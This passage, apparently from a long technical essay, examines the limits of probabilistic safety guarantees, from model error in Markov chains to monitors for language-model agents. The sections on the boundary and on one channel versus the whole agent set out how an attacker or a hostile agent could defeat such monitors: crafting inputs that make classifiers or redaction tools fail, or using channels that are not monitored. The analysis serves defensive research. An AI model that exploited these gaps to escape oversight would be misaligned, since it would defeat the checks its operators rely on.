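If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the pump's limit of 0.02, it gives 150 episodes, close to the exact figure of 149. Civil aviation often requires fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour from a critical system, and showing that by testing would take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the test.

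Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this requirement reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Faster testing helps only in special cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it handles ten inputs a second and engineers test it in real time, they would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. A system that receives one input a day is much easier to test, because engineers could feed it ten inputs a second and expect a failure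 within 16 months. But real-time control systems rarely work so slowly.

Another idea is to combine several less reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail only once in ten billion uses. But programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which an extra program improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

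A proof covers every run of the model in one calculation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and the real product may behave differently. Engineers therefore need to know how much a given error in the model can change the failure probability.

### The price of model error

The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. When the pump's true chance of failing in one step was 0.02 instead of 0.01, and its chance of recovering was lower by the same amount, the distance was 0.01.

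Now suppose that in every situation that can arise, the real probabilities for the next state are within distance e of some behaviour the model allows. Imagine running the real system and the model side by side from the same state, with the random draws arranged so that the two agree as often as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most e, so the probability that they separate at some point in T steps is at most T × e. As long as they stay together, the real system fails only if the model does. Therefore

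real failure probability ≤ M + T × e

where M is the highest probability of failure within T steps that the model allows. For Markov chains, Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly lower limit, with 1 − (1 − e)^T in place of T × e, and show that it is the best possible in general.

An encounter in the early ACAS X model lasted 40 steps, and the worst starting state had a collision risk of about 1 in 1,400. If the model's error were 10^−5 per step, it would add at most 0.0004 to that risk. The real risk would then be at most about 1 in 900, which is still informative.

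With 10,000 steps and an error of 10^−3 per step, the bound adds 10 to the model's probability. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. Bian and Abate's version adds 0.99995, so it is also of little use. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes.

The difference can be this large. If a model leaves out a cause of failure that occurs with probability 10^−3 at every step, the real system almost certainly fails within 10,000 steps, even if the model never does. But the true difference is often much smaller. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that such bounds assume the maximum error throughout and ignore that some runs have already ended. The pump's episodes have no time limit, so T × e is infinite. Yet the error of 0.01 raised the failure probability only from 0.011 to 0.022, because an average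 episode spends 1.1 steps in the warning state. For a Markov chain that ends this quickly, engineers can replace T with the model's expected number of steps.

Small errors are more dangerous when they push a system steadily in one direction. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) compares a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down with one that has a slight upward bias. The unbiased walk keeps crossing its starting point forever, while the biased one eventually drifts away. If a hazard lies 100 steps below the start and the walk goes up with probability 0.51, the probability that it ever reaches the hazard is (0.49/0.51)^100, or about 0.018. If the true probability of going up is 0.50, the walk reaches the hazard with probability 1. A neural certificate could correctly prove a limit of 0.02 for the biased walk, but that limit would not hold for the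 real system if the model overstated the upward probability by one percentage point.

### Where an estimate of the error comes from

The simplest case is a model that lists the possible next states without giving their probabilities. Engineers can watch the real system and count the steps on which it enters a state not on the list. If this never happens in 300,000 steps, the rule of three limits its rate to 10^−5 per step with 95% confidence, which adds 0.0004 to the bound over 40 steps.

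However, 300,000 steps also make up 7,500 complete encounters. If none of them ends in a failure, the rule of three directly limits the failure probability to 3/7,500, again 0.0004. The proof therefore saves no data, but the same observations can support proofs about other policies, provided the error is just as small in the states those policies reach.

By the same arithmetic, aviation requires T × e to stay below 10^−9 for an hour. At one step a second, the error must be below about 3 × 10^−13 per step, which would take three billion hours to observe. A proof can therefore support such a low failure rate only if most of the evidence for the model comes from sources other than such observation. These might be physical laws tested in many other settings, the record of a valve already in use at thousands of plants, or a design that makes a departure physically impossible.

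Models with exact probabilities need even more data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a standard result for choosing the best-fitting model from N candidates, one of which must be correct. After n observations, with confidence 1 − δ,

average of e² ≤ 2 × ln(N/δ) / n

For a million candidates and 95% confidence, reducing the typical error to 10^−5 takes about 340 billion observations. This is a good reason to use ranges or lists of possibilities when data are limited.

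These estimates are also averages over the situations in the data, and a new policy can change which situations arise. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor, then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data didn't include the forklifts there. Suppose the model is perfect in the corridor and has an error of 0.5 in the shortcut, which accounts for one in 1,000 steps in the data. The average error is 0.0005 over the data, but 0.25 for a policy that spends half its time in the shortcut.

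Training can make this worse because a policy earns more reward in a model by finding places where the model is too optimistic. An adversary looks for such places deliberately. For example, proofs about software usually assume that computer memory keeps whatever a program writes to it, but a Rowhammer attack breaks this assumption by reading certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Ordinary use might never reveal the error, so years of normal operation would give a misleading estimate of e.

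One remedy is to bound the error everywhere instead of on average. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a simple mathematical model and the average prediction of a detailed simulator, with a stated confidence that the estimate holds over the whole state space. Any gap between the simulator and the real system is a separate error. Extending measurements to untested states requires some limit on how quickly the system's behaviour changes between states. Assuming such a limit is often reasonable for a motor or a tank, but much less so for software, where changing one character can change everything that follows.

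Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test whether a new policy is safe without estimating the simulator's error. They record real runs of a policy that is already safe and weight each run by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, compared with the safe one. A run that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. The weighted average estimates the new policy's expected safety cost before it acts in the real world, and a statistical test adds a margin for chance. A bad simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it may produce policies that need more data to pass the test.

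This works only when the new policy stays fairly close to the old one. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 40 steps, the run has a weight of about 45. If it is twice as likely at each step, the weight is about a trillion, and no realistic amount of data would give a useful bound. The real environment must also stay the same, so the method doesn't protect against an adversary who changes tactics.

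For general agents, there is usually not even a rough estimate of e. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task for AI agents, built from one model's attempt at the real task, and derives a bound of the same kind. The paper does not estimate the error per step, so the bound has no numerical value. It also warns that an agent from another model family may rely more on facts the simulator covers poorly.

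### The dispute over world models

These problems are central to a dispute about guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that combine an environment model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. ARIA's gatekeeper is one example. Supporters of these proposals usually call the environment model a world model.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that after proving a guarantee about a world model, developers still have to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent their time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause harm.

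Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for faults in the landing software. Their result covered only the software, so a broken transistor or an unexpected gust could still have destroyed the rover during landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

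Nora Ammann, who defends guaranteed safe AI, accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world. She agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying the weights of a large AI model is largely intractable, and proposes verifying its outputs instead. Her main reply is that the world model needs to be a sound over-approximation, not an exact description. For example, a model that states only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. In the formula M + T × e, a broader model reduces e because the events it excludes are less likely to happen.

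The drawback is that M goes up. If the chance of staying in warning remains 0.09, the highest one-step failure probability the model allows must be no more than about 0.018 for the pump to meet its limit of 0.02. Engineers who estimate the one-step failure probability at 0.01 can therefore allow for an error of 0.008 and still complete the proof. If their data can't rule out 0.019, the proof fails, even though the pump may be safe.

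A broad model of human behaviour can require so much caution that the system becomes useless. If a car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared and a pedestrian could be in its path within half a second, the car can't go faster than 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h, and still be guaranteed to stop in time. A model that excludes sudden steps into the road would permit normal speeds, but the proof would then omit one of the main hazards. By contrast, a broad model for a water tank reduces its usable depth by only a few centimetres.

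Ammann's second reply is that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they disagree, as in a simplex design. She mentions a table-tennis robot whose simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody had certified the approximation's error, but a monitor could detect if real shots began to differ from the simulation.

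The guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks one of its conditions, so a monitor can be useful even to people who believe the guarantee, though some critics disagree. But it helps only if it detects a departure from that condition before harm occurs. It can catch a valve that closes a little more slowly each month, but it can't do much about a pump whose true chance of failing in a step is 0.02 instead of 0.01. After 100 warnings, operators would expect about two failures instead of one, too small a difference to be clear evidence, and the pump would already have failed. The system also needs a safe backup, which an aircraft or a power grid may not have.

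Her third reply is that developers can keep horizons short by verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. With an error of 10^−3, a ten-step period adds only 0.01 to the bound. But 1,000 such periods add 10, the same as one run of 10,000 steps. Shorter periods reduce the total risk only if something improves between them, for example if new measurements correct the model or the system returns to a known safe state. Frequent stops also make the system less useful.

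Ammann limits her claims to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. AI systems have also become much better at proving theorems since the exchange, which makes M easier to compute. Estimating e still requires measurements that a faster prover doesn't supply, although AI may help people design experiments and write models.

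Hatfield-Dodds is right that a guarantee moves the problem, but that is progress when the new problem is easier. Checking whether a valve closes within ten seconds is much easier than checking whether a neural network will ever overfill a tank. Replacing "Will this agent harm anyone?" with "Does this model include everything people might do?" achieves far less, because the new question is about as hard as the old one.

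### Specifications that need a model of the world

A specification can move a problem in the same way. In one of the best-known disputes, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA to order should work only with a proof of safety, because someone might use them to produce a dangerous pathogen. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said this was asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

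A proof that a sequence is "harmless to humans" would need a model of what it could do in a human body, and nobody has one that is close to complete. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the mechanisms behind biological processes are often poorly understood. Researchers who study these processes use probabilistic model checking to see whether a proposed model agrees with experiments. If it disagrees, they learn something about the biology, but a safety guarantee needs a model they already have good reason to trust.

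Omohundro has replied that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Checking an order against the list requires no model of biology, and engineers can prove that the checking program is correct for every possible order, including one written by a very capable AI.

The board still has to decide what is harmless, so the hardest question now depends on human judgement rather than the proof. The list would also slow down researchers, who often need new sequences and would have to wait for approval. Ammann suggests a less restrictive rule that would reject any sequence with certain warning signs. This rule would still block some helpful gene therapies, and its safety would depend on biologists knowing all the relevant signs.

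Even a perfect check of the list leaves physical questions open. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether hidden changes or manufacturing defects make a machine differ from the one in the proof. Someone might also bypass the check. These are difficult security problems, but inspectors can work on them without predicting how a new organism would behave.

A precise specification can also be too weak, as the single-decision checks on the collision-avoidance networks were. A list of approved sequences would have the same problem if the board approved them carelessly. Engineers therefore need a separate reason to believe that meeting the specification prevents the harm they care about.

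### When a proof is informative

A small task can be a poor candidate for proof. A controller that sets the price of one product in a shop might use only the current price and stock level. A model checker could solve its MDP almost instantly, but competitors respond to the shop's prices, and last year's sales are little help in predicting how they would respond to a new pricing policy. The approved-list check might involve thousands of entries and an enormous number of possible orders, but its proof doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour.

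A proof about a model is most likely to hold in the real world when physics or deliberate design limits what can happen next, whatever the policy does. Evidence from ordinary operation is weaker because it covers only the situations that have arisen so far. It is weakest when people adapt to the system or an adversary is searching for gaps. In those cases, engineers should either include the adversary's possible actions in the model or physically prevent them.

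The time between safe states also matters. Errors have less time to build up in a tank that returns to a known level after every batch than in an agent that works for days and keeps changing its surroundings. Engineers also need a cautious action that has little downside, so that they can use a broad model without making the system useless. Finally, the system has to be able to measure whatever the specification forbids. A gauge can detect that a tank is nearly full, but no comparable instrument can detect that a message is about to mislead its reader.

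Two emergency braking systems could use the same network and the same inputs, distance and closing speed. One works on a closed test track, fenced to keep out people and animals, and the other works on a street outside a school. The two controllers take equally long to verify, but engineers can't limit what might suddenly appear in front of the car on the street as they can on the track.

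## Guarantees for language-model agents

A language-model agent works in less controlled conditions than a narrow controller does. For example, a company's office assistant might read files, draft documents and email them to suppliers. Nobody can list everything that the files, the suppliers' replies or the next request might contain.

Engineers can still try to prove properties of the assistant's language model, of a small Markov chain learned from records of the assistant's past runs, or of the boundary through which the assistant acts, such as the program that sends its emails. A proof about the language model would concern the text it produces from a given input. Proofs about the boundary are the most developed, but they cover the least of what the assistant does.

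### The network itself

For one fixed input and one exact output, the probability is easy to compute. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability that it writes a particular command of n tokens is

P(t₁ … tₙ | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | input, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If a forbidden command has nine tokens, and the model assigns each one probability 0.1 given the tokens before it, the probability of generating the whole command is one in a billion. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives this figure without running the model billions of times.

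Engineers want to know the probability that an agent will produce any harmful output on any input. The same harmful command can be worded in a vast number of ways, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens. Tools that verify single decisions can cover whole sets of inputs, but few of them work on transformers. Any such tool would also need a formal definition of "harmful output", which is hard to write because whether an email does harm often depends on who receives it.

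The practical alternative is to sample inputs and count failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 test runs without a serious failure support an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If a company's agents complete a million runs a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 300 serious failures a day.

Importance sampling can lower the limit on the failure rate without more tests. Testers draw risky inputs more often than they occur in practice, then give each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose all serious failures come from requests to share legal documents, which make up one request in 1,000. If 10,000 tests of such requests produce no failure, the rate among them is at most 3 in 10,000, so the rate among all requests is at most 3 in ten million. This limit is valid only if testers have identified every kind of request that can cause serious failures, so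 it would not hold if requests about salaries could cause them too.

These estimates also assume that inputs in deployment resemble those in the test. An attacker who finds the one input in a billion that causes a failure can send it repeatedly. An agent also changes its own inputs, because the result of each tool call becomes part of the text that the model reads next. A test of single requests may therefore never include the inputs that arise 50 steps into a task.

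### A Markov chain learned from past runs

Instead of analysing the network, engineers can watch what the agent does and model that. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts an agent's failures in this way. It works as follows:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state.
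2. The program translates recorded runs, called traces, into sequences of these states and counts the moves between them.
3. It turns the counts into the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.
4. The model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

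For the third step, Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation to every move that the expert considers possible. If the traces contain n_i moves out of state i, of which n_ij go to state j, and k_i next states are possible, then

P(i, j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

With 30 observed moves and four possible next states, add-one smoothing gives a move that never occurred a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. Without smoothing, the chain would assign zero probability to any accident not yet recorded.

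The method comes with a statistical error bound. With enough traces, and with confidence 1 − δ,

| P_learned(safe) − P_true(safe) | ≤ ε

Wang and colleagues calculate how many traces this takes for a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Their driving tasks require between 185 and 1,016 traces without the correction, which they drop because it would make the requirement impractically large. For their household tasks, they keep the correction and get a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once, which requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces.

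The experiments used 30 traces per task to test whether the monitor was useful with little data. With so few traces, the reported results carry no certificate. A margin of ten percentage points would also be too wide for many purposes, such as showing that a system meets the pump's limit of 0.02.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires 185 runs to estimate a failure rate to the same precision by counting failed runs, without a Markov chain. The chain therefore saves no data in estimating the overall failure rate, but it adds a separate estimate for each state along the way, which a monitor needs to intervene before the failure.

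The household experiments used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor detected a risk, it either stopped the task or let the agent continue with a warning added to its instructions.

| Response to a predicted risk | Intervenes if chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the task | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the task | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
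| Stop the task | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the task | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the task led to about 1.3 fewer completed tasks for every unsafe outcome it prevented. Warning the agent prevented more than two unsafe outcomes for every completed task lost, but it left over five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping did. The traces came from an agent that received no warnings, so the chain doesn't describe how an agent behaves after reading one.

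The driving experiments used Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, rather than a language model. They were meant to show that the monitor works with any kind of policy. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe runs and warned of every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but less than a second ahead in three scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but also raised an alarm on every safe run.

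More traces would reduce the statistical error but wouldn't correct a poor choice of states. Suppose "stove on, robot out of the kitchen" covers two equally common situations. In one, the robot is on its way back and the risk of a fire is 1%. In the other, someone has just given it another job and the risk is 39%. The chain gives a risk of 20% in both, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 raises no alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover errors from the choice of states. This gap is serious for language-model agents, whose next action can depend on anything they have read so far.

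Some guarantees rest on a Markov chain whose probabilities are assumed rather than estimated from data. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, model a process in which a language model writes software and revises it until a verifier accepts it. They assume four stages, each with probability δ of succeeding on any attempt, and prove that the process takes 4/δ attempts on average, or eight when δ = 0.5. Their 90,000 trials simulated this same chain, so the close agreement with the predicted average confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a real language model's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next.

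### The boundary

A reference monitor is a program that intercepts each tool call an agent makes and decides whether to let it run, much as a shield does with commands to a pump. Some of its rules are simple, such as "never write to a file outside this folder". Others depend on facts that nobody knows for certain. For example, the office assistant must not email confidential information to a supplier, but the monitor has to rely on an imperfect classifier to tell which of thousands of files are confidential.

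*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) proposes a way to handle this uncertainty. It starts from a weakness in ordinary monitors, which turn each probability into a yes or no before applying the rules. Suppose an agent is about to send a summary of two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first message contains protected information and a 0.25 probability that the second does. With a threshold of 0.50, the monitor treats both messages as harmless and allows the call.

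The rule, however, concerns the chance that at least one message contains protected information. That chance depends on how often both messages contain it, which can't be determined from the classifier's output.

| Relation between the two messages | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Neither | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second is sensitive only when the first is | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
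| Independent | 0.3375 | 0.1375 | 0.1125 | 0.4125 | 0.5875 |
| Never both sensitive | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Every row is consistent with the classifier. If the monitor has to guarantee that the risk is below 0.50, it must use 0.70 and block the call.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. They start with basic facts, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability. If a tool removes confidential passages, for example, engineers can get an upper limit on its failure probability by testing it on documents with known contents. As with the pump, 149 independent tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.02 at 95% confidence.

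Rules then carry these facts through each tool call. They are written in Datalog, a simple logic language:

- A copy of a file is sensitive if the original is.
- A merged file is sensitive if either of its sources is.
- A redacted file is sensitive if the original is and the redaction fails.

In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and emails the copy to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The redacted version of A is sensitive only if redaction fails, so its probability of being sensitive is at most 0.1. The emailed file is therefore sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three events were independent, the probability would be 0.272. A monitor that blocks any risk of 0.3 or more would stop the email if it used the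 upper bound, but allow it if it assumed independence.

Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate risk. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool on a file twice, and each run has a 0.1 probability of missing a name. If the failures were independent, the probability of both runs missing it would be 0.01. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

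To find the worst case in general, the method considers every possible world, meaning every way of marking the facts true or false. Each world x has an unknown probability μ(x), and the monitor solves

maximise Σ μ(x) over all worlds in which the outgoing file is sensitive

The probabilities must add up to 1, agree with the limits on the basic facts, and be zero for any world that breaks a rule. These conditions form a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently for its size. But n facts give 2ⁿ worlds, so 50 facts would mean about 10¹⁵ unknowns.

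The team's main contribution is a smaller problem whose answer is never too low. It keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which takes about 1,300 numbers for 50 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because engineers can break any rule with many conditions into steps with at most two. The numbers go into a matrix M, which must satisfy

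wᵀ M w ≥ 0 for every list of weights w

Any actual probability distribution meets this condition, because the left side is then the average of a squared number. This kind of problem is called a semidefinite program. Every distribution that the exact program allows also satisfies the constraints of the smaller one, so the smaller program's maximum can't be below the true worst case.

The computed bound can also be higher than the true maximum, because some matrices that pass the test don't correspond to any distribution. For the two messages, the constraints that Solko-Breslin and colleagues list give a bound of about 0.80 instead of the true maximum of 0.70, because they allow the computed probability that both messages are sensitive to be slightly below zero. Requiring that probability to be at least zero would bring the bound back to 0.70. Errors in this direction block harmless actions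 but don't let risky ones through.

### How well the bound performed

The team tested the method on shell commands and on recorded agent runs. The records contained no probabilities, so the team generated the error rates of the classifiers and redaction tools at random. They also left out any run with more than 12 basic facts and rules, because they needed the exact answer for comparison.

With risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the method blocked every action that the exact program would have blocked. The proof guarantees this, apart from numerical error, so the rate of unnecessary blocks is more informative. The method made no unnecessary blocks in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth, 98.3% of its blocks were correct. A check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

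A simulation that assumed independence missed between 8% and 40% of the actions that the exact program would have blocked, partly because of how it sampled uncertain probabilities. With the upper limit of each range as input, it still missed 4–17% on the shell commands. The yes-or-no monitor missed between 3.5% and 30%, even with the best threshold found.

These experiments show that the small program gives nearly the same answers as the large one on short runs. They don't measure how many leaks the monitor would prevent in a real company, because the probabilities were invented.

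The method has more trouble with long runs. If an agent merges 50 files and each has a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound is 1, which would block the email under any limit. If the files were independent, the probability that at least one is sensitive would be 0.64. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe this looseness as an inherent consequence of assuming nothing about how the facts are related, and it resembles the way model error accumulates over long horizons. Engineers can tighten the bound by specifying which facts tend to occur together. The method also requires someone to write a rule for every tool. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own programs, and nobody can write rules for those in advance.

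The team also assume that an attacker can control the agent's instructions and the documents it reads, and can know the monitor's rules, but can't change how often the tools fail. They suggest that this last assumption could be justified if the tools receive only trusted inputs or if engineers have made them robust to manipulation, but they leave it to others to test whether either condition holds.

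The bound depends on this assumption. In the example with files A and B, if someone could write file A so that redaction always failed, the correct bound would rise from 0.3 to 1, but the monitor would still use 0.3. The method allows for any relation between the facts, but it requires each individual probability to be correct. The assumption is hardest to defend for an office assistant, which reads documents from outsiders all day, and this is one of the settings where companies would most want the monitor.

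### Writing the rule

A proof about the boundary also needs a formal rule, but people usually say what they want in ordinary language. Suppose the company says that no contract may go to a supplier until the legal department has approved it. One formula requires approval before the email is sent. Another requires only that approval happen eventually. The two look similar to someone who rarely reads formulas, but the second lets the assistant send the contract before it is approved, even if a monitor enforces the formula perfectly.

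*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, calls this translation step the bottleneck for verifying agents' plans. Its main evidence is that language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of planning problems correctly.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models translate a description of a task, such as turning stacks of blocks upside down, into a standard planning language. The translation has to state the starting state and the goal. A program then checked whether it described the same problem as a correct answer, even if the wording differed. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid code and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers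 had trained on the task.

These numbers are a poor guide to what models can do now. They date from 2024 and cover three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls or paint tiles. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domains don't use, which is more a mistake of convention than of understanding. The test also involved starting positions and goals, not safety rules. For temporal logic, which is closer to what monitoring requires, Dantas and colleagues cite accuracies between 44% and 86%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

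The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% shows that an automatic check can confirm that a formula is valid, or that a plan exists, without detecting that the formula or plan is for the wrong problem. Zuo and colleagues could detect such errors because they had the correct answers. A company writing its first rules for an office assistant has no correct answers to compare against, so somebody has to read each formula and think through what it allows. Better translators would help, but small error rates add up. If each of 20 rules has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

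### The cost in completed tasks

Blocking unsafe actions is easy if the agent doesn't also have to complete its tasks. For example, a monitor that blocks every email prevents leaks by email, but it also stops the agent from sending legitimate ones. Researchers therefore also count how many tasks agents complete without breaking a rule.

The other headline figure in the review by Dantas and colleagues comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), where blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents handled simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In some runs, a second copy of the same language model checked each proposed action against the rules. The table compares these runs with runs that had no checker.

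| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion never fell in these results, because it was already close to zero before anyone added a checker. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the results as enforcement reducing that rate. The checker roughly doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens the agents used, but it had little effect on how many tasks they completed.

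The 94% is also limited because it applies to one model in the shop setting and counts proposed actions, while a single violation makes a whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the checker catches each with probability 0.941, it catches all ten only about 54% of the time, assuming independence.

The study provides little evidence about formal monitors, because its checker was a prompted language model with no proof of correctness. Both agents were small open models that could barely do the job within the rules. A perfect monitor would have stopped every violation, but it would not have made the agents more capable.

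A stronger agent with a different kind of enforcement did much better. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C checks temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call and makes it produce an allowed alternative if the call would break one. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to reduce task success, at least when the rules are clear and the agent can find another way to do the work.

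All of these numbers are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues used a scale from medicine to rate nine main claims from the literature. None received the top rating, and seven received the lowest, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the translation result, the 94% result, ProbGuard's early warnings and the perfect compliance of systems such as Agent-C. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their own review. One person selected the studies and missed 11 relevant papers, which a later check found. Only one of the 38 studies, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model of the agent.

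### One channel and the whole agent

The DeepMind bound doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do, which is a considerable advantage over sampling the network or learning a chain from traces. If the facts and rules are right, the limit on the risk of an email leaking confidential information is the same whether the assistant is honest, confused or controlled by an attacker. The bound also still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the new agent acts through the same tools.

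That independence depends on the assumption that attackers can't influence tool failures. The assumption has to cover the agent too, because the agent often supplies the text that the classifiers and redaction tools process. An honest agent has no reason to write text that a classifier will misjudge, but a guarantee that also covers hostile agents requires tools that stay reliable when a capable opponent chooses their inputs. Dantas and colleagues cite a security system at Meta that cut the success rate of attacks on a benchmark to 1.75%. That is a good result, but it applies only to the attacks in that benchmark, and new attacks may succeed more often.

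The bound also covers only the monitored channel. The assistant might be able to email files, post to a shared calendar, edit a public web page and open support tickets. If engineers can limit the risk on each of ten channels to 0.02, the total risk across them is at most 0.2, but if they overlook an eleventh, they have no limit on the total. Finding and closing overlooked channels is ordinary security work, and a better probability calculation doesn't help with it.

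Even if every channel had a monitor, the guarantee would cover only confidential information. The assistant could still send the right supplier a contract with the wrong price, promise a delivery date that the factory can't meet or delete the only copy of a file. Engineers can write a rule against deleting files, but a rule against bad prices would need a model of what the company should be willing to pay. The company may be using the assistant precisely because it can work that out.

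Developers can prove more about an agent if they fix its workflow in advance as a diagram of permitted steps. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks diagrams of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a rule about human approval. For the office assistant, a check like this could prove that every contract passes through the legal department before it leaves the company, but not that the lawyer will notice the wrong price.

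## The case for concentrating on narrow controllers, and the case against

A company can prove that its office assistant sends no contract without approval, but it can't prove that the prices in the contract are right. For a water tank or a collision-avoidance table, a proof can cover much more of what might go wrong. This contrast suggests putting verification effort into narrow controllers and leaving general agents to other methods. The argument for doing so has four premises:

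1. Engineers can obtain informative guarantees for narrow controllers, but nobody will obtain them for general agents in time.
2. The subsystems that engineers can verify guard against harms that matter.
3. Narrow verified systems can do enough of the work people want from AI.
4. Effort spent on guarantees for general agents yields little, so redirecting it loses little.

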